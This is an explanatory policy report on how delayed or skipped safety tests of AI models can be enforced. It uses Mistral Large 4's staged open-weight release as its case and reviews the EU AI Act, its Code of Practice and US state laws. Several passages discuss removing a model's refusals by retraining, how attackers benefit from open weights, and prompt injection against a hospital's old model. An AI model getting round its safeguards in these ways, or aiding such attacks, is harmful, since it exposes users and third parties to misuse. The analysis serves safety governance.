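Mistral released its largest model in two stages, which gave it a chance to act on bad results before it lost control of the weights. It opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 to API customers on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the planned date for the weights as 27 October. Mistral published them on 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). That was two days after the reported date but within Mistral's deadline.

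Mistral said it would spend the weeks in between red-teaming the model, which means attacking it to find weaknesses. Security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would take part, using a version with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities. Testing that version was sensible because people who download the weights can reduce the moderation themselves.

No separate report on the red-teaming is known to have come out before the weights. Mistral had promised to do the testing but not to publish a report. The public did have some independent evidence of the model's hacking ability, because Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, had tested the preview. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* published the scores in October, before the weights were released.

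Mistral published the main safety figure for the released model alongside the weights. It reported that, in its own test, the model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests drawn from three standard test sets, the highest rate it had measured among open models. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly.

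A 96.6% refusal rate protects less when a model's weights can be downloaded than when the model is hosted. If each attempt at a request independently had a 3.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about half. (Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time.) A hosting company can notice the repeated attempts and suspend the account, but a person running the model privately can keep trying indefinitely. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that Mistral also warned that its API protections do not automatically come with the weights, so anyone who hosts the model has to add their own.

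#### The released model was not the preview

Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks, so the partners who tested the preview had not tested the exact weights the public received.

| Measure | Preview | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding with a command line) | 28% | 41% |
| CyberGym-E2E (reproducing and patching real security flaws) | 82% | 79% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 50 | 51 |
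| Refusal of malicious hacking requests | 95% | 97% |

The preview results predicted the final model's hacking ability and refusals well but its coding ability poorly. Mistral could not have known this in advance. It could have avoided the uncertainty by finishing training earlier and using the last week or two to test the final weights, though it might then have lost some of the 13-point coding gain or had to publish the weights later.

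### How long people use old weights

An old open-weight model can have many suppliers, so its developer cannot retire it everywhere. One example is Mistral Large 3, which dates from December 2025. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* documents the model on NVIDIA's platform. Hugging Face's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* describes a compressed copy in a third party's account and explains how to run it on Red Hat's server software. Both would remain if Mistral deleted its own copy.

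It is much harder to establish how many people use such models. Download counts can be too high or too low as a measure of use. A company whose servers fetch the files every time they start may account for thousands of downloads, while another company may download a model once and serve it to a million people. The counts also miss copies that people share elsewhere. A high count for an old model is evidence that something still depends on it, but weak evidence of how many people do.

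Developers also build newer models from old weights. WizardLM-2 was a modified Mixtral, and Mistral plans to build a range of specialised models on Large 4. A flaw in a base model may carry over to the models built on it, and users of those models may not know what the base model is.

### Why a missed test might always matter

A late safety test of a hosted model loses much of its value as customers leave the model. Some people argue that this never happens with open weights, because anyone can still run the model and so the test's results still matter to somebody.

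Even a low level of continued use can add up over time. Suppose Tern 2, the imaginary model from earlier, had been an open-weight model whose use settled at 5% of its peak. Over ten years, that use would equal six months at the peak, and most of it would come after an evaluation that arrived two years late. These numbers are invented, and an open-weight model could also fall out of use entirely within a year. But its developer cannot ensure this by switching the model off, as it could with a hosted one.

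The argument also applies to people who find a new use for an old model. A criminal, for example, might take an interest in a forgotten model because it has an ability that nobody tested for.

### The argument from added risk

The best reply is that an old model adds little risk once stronger models are freely available. A person planning a cyberattack will presumably use the best model they can get. If that is a newer model, the old model's abilities don't affect the attack, and defenders would learn little from testing them.

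For one person and one task, the extra ability that a model provides is:

A = max(0, s − b)

Here *s* is the model's score on the task, and *b* is the best score among the other models the person could use. If another available model does the task at least as well, this model adds nothing.

This reply is strong for Mistral Large 4, because it applied on the day the weights came out. The model scored 51 on the Cyber Index, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which was already available to download, scored 56. The two tied at 79% on CyberGym-E2E. By these measures, Mistral gave attackers with suitable hardware little they didn't already have. The same reasoning applies to WizardLM-2, whose base model produced more toxic text than it did.

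The reply has several limits, however.

A model that is stronger overall may be weaker at the task in question. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 45 on Artificial Analysis' general index and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42, but on CyberGym-E2E, GLM-5.3 scored 29% and the Flash model scored 74%. Refusals may account for part of such a gap, and they are the reason GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on the same test. Whether or not refusals contribute, a general ranking is a poor way to estimate *b*.

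The best model available to someone also depends on their hardware. Mistral's compressed version of Large 4 needs four of Nvidia's data-centre chips. People with a single home computer can't run it, so for private use their best option may be a much older and smaller model. They could rent access to a larger one, but then a hosting company might see what they were doing.

Small additions also accumulate. If five developers each publish a model that is 3 points better at a dangerous task than the last, each can say that its model added very little, but together they have added 15 points. If nobody tested the earlier models properly, *b* is also unknown.

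The reply's most important limit is that it covers only deliberate misuse. A better model elsewhere does not protect a hospital that runs an old model vulnerable to prompt injection. The hospital's staff didn't choose the model for its flaws and may not know about them. The extent of harms like this depends on how many people still use the model, so a missed test would remain useful for as long as they do.

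### When someone removes the safeguards

Open weights make it possible to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Mistral's licence for Large 4 allows further training in general, and the version it gave its partners shows that a model's moderation can be separated from its abilities. In the medical advice experiment described earlier, a modest amount of extra training made a small open-weight model give harmful answers.

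This weakens the claim that a missed test always matters, at least for refusal tests. Mistral's 96.6% applies to the weights as published, not to a copy that someone has retrained to comply, so a missing test makes no difference to an attacker who can do that retraining. The figure is still useful to a company that runs the unmodified model for its customers.

Tests of dangerous abilities become more important once refusals are removed, because the model's ability is then the main limit on what an attacker can do with it. Comparisons between an old model and a new one should therefore use versions of both without refusals. Otherwise *s* and *b* partly measure how often the models refuse. If the newer model is stronger but its safeguards are harder to remove, the older one could still be more useful to an attacker.

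### What people can do with a late finding

A late finding about open weights can still reduce harm, though its effect depends on other people's cooperation.

The developer can put a warning on the model's download page, but the warning will reach only new users who download from that page, not people who already have the files or get them from another account. A company running the model might respond by adding a filter, restricting what the model can do, or switching to another model.

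Hosting companies can do more, because they can act for all their customers at once. In January 2026, Together AI moved everyone using a small Mistral model to a larger one. Most people who use a model as large as Mistral Large 4 probably use it through a hosting company, so a decision by a few hosts could affect most of its users. But hosts may decide to keep a model available, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2 when it commissioned the missing test itself.

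A developer can keep some influence over hosts through its licence. According to news.at, companies that want to offer Mistral Large 4 as a service need a separate commercial licence from Mistral. Mistral therefore has a list of official hosts to warn, and it might also be able to make safety updates a condition of the licence. It could not rely on its ordinary misuse rules for this, because its *Usage Policy* excludes models that run on customers' or partners' infrastructure.

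Developers can also use the finding to improve the next release, as they can with a hosted model, and people building specialised models can use it to choose a different base. For an old model with few users, these uses may be the largest benefit.

Publishing a flaw is riskier when a model's weights are open than when the model is hosted. If an evaluator finds a new way around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can fix it before anyone publishes the details. With open weights, some copies will never receive the fix, so the details remain useful to attackers. Evaluators may do better to publish the conclusion and share the method only with the developer and the main hosts, although users would then have to trust a result they could not check.

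A developer loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights, so important tests should be due before then. A preview through the developer's own API is a good way to make time for them, because the developer can still change or withdraw the model. Mistral's preview lasted 23 days, long enough for automated tests and some red-teaming but probably too short for a trial with human participants. A developer that thinks such a trial is necessary would have to withhold the weights for longer, even if a competitor released a better model in the meantime.

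## Duties tied to the developer or the calendar instead of the model

A developer can easily drop a promise about one model once it has a newer one. Lawmakers can make that harder by placing the duty on the developer, which outlasts its models, or by setting a deadline that applies regardless of later releases. European and American rules do some of each, but they mostly require developers to assess risks and report on them, and seldom require them to finish a particular test they have postponed.

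Suppose a developer releases Model A on 1 March 2026 and promises to publish a trial with human participants by 1 June. On 15 May, with the trial unfinished, it releases Model B and recommends it to everyone. It keeps serving Model A until February 2027. The developer's remaining obligations on 1 June depend on which rules apply to it and where it made the promise.

### When a new version counts as the same model

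The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them with fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Fines became possible two months after Model A's trial was due. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but did not postpone these duties.

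The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model very broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, shortens this to "never a new model".

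If Model B is Model A with more training, the law treats the two as one model that the developer has updated. If Model B comes from a new pre-training run, there are two models, and the developer must keep assessing the risks of each while people use it. Either way, the duty to assess Model A's risks continues after 15 May. Developers can give either kind of release a new version number, so the number doesn't show which case applies.

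This definition prevents a developer from escaping its duties by renaming a model, but it also makes it easier to claim that a test of one version fulfils a promise about another. If the developer ran its trial on Model B in July, it could claim to have tested the same model, even if further training had changed the behaviour that the trial measures. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could adopt a narrower one.

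The rule is different when another company modifies the model. That company normally becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Suppose the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so that the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that spent 10²¹ operations on training the model to stop refusing harmful requests would reach one twenty-thousandth of the threshold. (These figures are invented.)

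The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that much smaller amounts of fine-tuning have materially changed an open-weight model's abilities. Compute is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of whether an earlier safety result still applies.

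### What the Code of Practice requires

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signatories must complete a full assessment of a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market. If that assessment depends on a trial, the developer can't postpone the trial until June. If Model A's developer followed the Code, Model A's trial would have to go beyond the required assessment, for example by studying more thoroughly a risk that quicker tests had already shown to be acceptable.

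The Code is more lenient about paperwork. A developer normally gives its report on a new model to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, by release day. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it first submits an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable. For Model A, the extension would run out on 20 March. This limit is tight compared with the late public reports described earlier, of which only Meta's report on Muse Spark came out within 15 business days of the model.

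After release, the developer has to update its report if anything materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. New training, new tools and serious incidents can all do this. If the developer deliberately makes a change that has this effect, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

#### The six-monthly update

The Code also requires an update at least every six months, but only for models "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". Model A's first update would be due around 1 September. Model B would have been available for three and a half months by then, so Model A would probably no longer qualify. None of the eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models in the earlier table of release intervals was still current after 26 weeks. At that pace, a flagship's six-month update might never be due. But "models" is plural, so the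 AI Office could reasonably apply the requirement to a recent predecessor too.

A developer can also skip the update if the model hasn't changed, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. The second exemption nearly makes replacement an official excuse. This makes some sense, because the new model needs its own full assessment and evaluators' time is limited. But customers who stay on the older model gain nothing from the exemption, and the Code has no rule for what happens if the new release is delayed.

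The Code still partly covers older versions. Its glossary, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines a model to include all the versions that together create the risk, including those that are "used widely". The developer also has to monitor a model until the model is retired. If many customers stayed with Model A, the developer would still have to watch for problems. But monitoring mostly catches harm that has begun to appear, while the trial could have found a dangerous ability before anyone used it.

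#### Models similar to one already assessed

A developer can do less for a "similarly safe or safer model", which is one that compares well with a model it has already assessed. It doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators, send six-monthly updates or publish a summary. For each risk, the model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
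- The model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from small increases that don't matter.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

Model B would probably fail a comparison with Model A, because new flagships are usually more capable. But once Model B had passed a full assessment, the developer could use the comparison in reverse and argue that the weaker Model A was at least as safe and needed no more attention. This is a legal version of the argument that testing a successor makes testing its predecessor unnecessary.

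The conditions deal well with abilities, but they cover behaviour only as far as the developer has tested it, because only known differences count. OpenAI could tell that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted prompt injection less well than GPT-6 Astra because it had tested both. The Code does require developers to leave a wide margin for uncertainty, which helps if they apply it honestly.

Leaving Model A's assessment unfinished could also cause problems later. A model can serve as the standard of comparison only if it has passed a full assessment or was released before the Code, and only if there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If it later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another standard or do the work it skipped, during which two or three newer models could be released.

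#### An annual check on the developer

The most useful rule for a lapsed test requires a signatory to assess, at least every 12 months, whether it has followed its own safety framework. The assessment must include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence", and if a failure could recur, the signatory must also plan how to correct it. If the developer had committed to Model A's trial in its framework, it would have to record the failure by 1 March 2027, whatever it had released in the meantime.

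That is nine months after the deadline, but the reasons might show whether developers drop tests because of new models, which the public cases can't establish. The public may never see them, though. The Code's rule on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but doesn't mention the yearly assessment. Developers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

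Developers must keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, so the AI Office could ask in 2030 which tests Model A underwent.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. As enacted in 2025, the law requires a transparency report by the time a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one.

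The California duties of Model A's developer therefore depend largely on where it made its promise. If the promise was in the framework, missing the June deadline could be a violation, and releasing Model B would not change that. The penalty for breaking the framework would probably not apply if the promise was only in a launch announcement.

Even a promise in the framework may be hard to enforce. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions. If the developer of Model A had committed to run further trials "as appropriate", it could easily defend not running them. Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks could also encourage them to write vaguer ones.

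New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, both too late to help with a deadline in June 2026. Annual audits suit this kind of promise because they happen whether or not the model is still current. But an audit might come almost a year after the missed deadline, and the auditor would find the missing trial only by checking the past year's promises as well as the models then on sale.

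### Risk Reports and embedded evaluators

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, adopted in February 2026, provides for periodic Risk Reports. These have an advantage over system cards because the developer must still publish the next one after a model is gone. A July report would include Model A if it covered every model in use rather than only the newest. Even then, readers would learn about the missing trial only if the report listed unfinished tests as well as results.

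In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. These evaluators could learn about a postponed test from the staff who postponed it, which journalists and auditors mostly can't do. They might also find slow tests that the developer never announced.

The evaluators' usefulness would depend on the terms of their contracts. An evaluator who finds that the company has abandoned a trial can help the public only if the contract lets them publish that. The evaluators would also feel some of the pressure to move on to the newest model that the company's own staff feel, so somebody would need to keep a list of what they left unfinished.

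Both arrangements are voluntary, so the developer can change them. If its policy promised a report every six months and it switched to yearly reports in May, it could skip the July report, which would have covered Model A, without missing a deadline.

### Four ways to design the duty

Most of these rules are built from four basic designs, each of which would treat Model A differently.

| Design | What happens to Model A's trial | Main weakness |
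|---|---|---|
| A test before each release | The developer finishes it before 1 March or delays the model | It costs time, and the developer may cut it short |
| A fixed deadline for each model | It is still due on 1 June | Evaluators may spend time on a model that few people use |
| A trigger on measured change | Model B may need a new test, but nothing triggers Model A's | Somebody has to define a large enough change |
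| A regular report on all models in use | The next report has to cover Model A | The report may be late and say little about each model |

#### Testing before release

Testing before release is the only one of these designs that gives people the results before they start using the model. It works best for automated tests and short periods of outside testing. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. That is four weeks, or about two-fifths of the interval between flagship releases at OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing can overlap with the end of training, but then evaluators may not test the final weights, as happened with Mistral Large 4.

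A trial with human participants could take longer than the interval between model releases. If the law required one before every release, developers would have a strong incentive to shrink the trial to fit the schedule. A small trial might find nothing because it had too few participants. If the risk were serious enough, delaying the model would be better.

#### A fixed deadline

A deadline is the simplest protection against replacement, because the release of Model B doesn't postpone it. It has to be short enough to be useful, so regulators could set it at three months or the release of a successor, whichever came first. The developer of Model A would then have to finish the evaluation by 15 May or hold back Model B, and couldn't avoid the evaluation by releasing Model B sooner.

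These duties can require tests that have become pointless. If an alias moved nearly all of Model A's users to Model B on 15 May, a long trial of Model A could waste money. A regulator would need the power to excuse the developer in writing, with a public reason. It could also let one trial cover several versions, as the FDA did when it combined orders for similar medical devices.

#### A trigger on measured change

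A trigger saves work when little has changed, but it is hard to decide how much change should set it off. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current rules rely on words such as "material" and "substantial" without tying them to thresholds for behaviour. They also criticise the Commission's measure of computing power for missing many changes around the model, such as new system prompts or routing. Their own thresholds, mentioned earlier, would also require a full evaluation when a model showed a dangerous ability for the first time.

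Small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a new evaluation. Suppose a rule requires one when the refusal rate falls by five percentage points, and a developer makes three updates that each lower it by two points. If evaluators compare each update only with the one before, none triggers an evaluation, although the rate has fallen by six points. Evaluators should compare each version with the last one that was fully evaluated.

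The design has a more basic flaw for deferred tests. Nobody has finished Model A's trial, and if the developer leaves the model unchanged, no trigger will ever require it. Even if the model changes, the change can't be measured without a first result to compare with, so a trigger works only after somebody has done the original test.

#### A regular report

A report every six months would cover two or three new flagships from a developer that replaces its flagship every 65 to 70 days. If the reports came out on 1 January and 1 July and covered only current models, they would never mention Model A, because it would not be the newest model on either date. The Future of Life Institute's index missed six flagship models between two editions in much the same way.

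Covering every model in use solves that problem but creates more work. A developer that releases a flagship every ten weeks and serves each for a year has about five in use at once, as well as its smaller models. Writing at length about all of them could take evaluators away from testing. The reports could cover unchanged models more briefly, as long as they still listed any overdue tests.

These designs are easy to combine because they suit different tests. Developers could run quick tests before release and set a date for every slow one. The regular report would list each promised test, including those for models they have since replaced. The Code already contains much of this, including an assessment before release, triggers for updates and a yearly check on broken commitments. Its main gap is that developers don't have to set dates for extra tests they run after release.

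### Whether regular reports arrive on time

The public record of regular AI reports is not yet long enough to judge how punctual they are. Risk Reports under Anthropic's new policy date only from 2026, the embedded evaluators are newer, and the Illinois audits have not begun. In the EU, developers send their reports to the AI Office, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an update was late, an exemption applied or the developer forgot.

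The AI Office can check whether companies meet these duties if it has enough staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, which should be manageable. But in a 2025 statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, they warned that the AI Office had few staff and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. A small team that receives a new report from each company every few weeks might well leave the old models until last, as the developers do.

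The best available record of companies filing regular reports comes from medicine, where drug companies sent the FDA about 87% of the yearly reports they owed in the year to September 2024. That is fairly encouraging for regular reports on AI, although drug companies have had decades to get used to the system. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 covered a superseded model, but it was a pilot, not part of a regular series.
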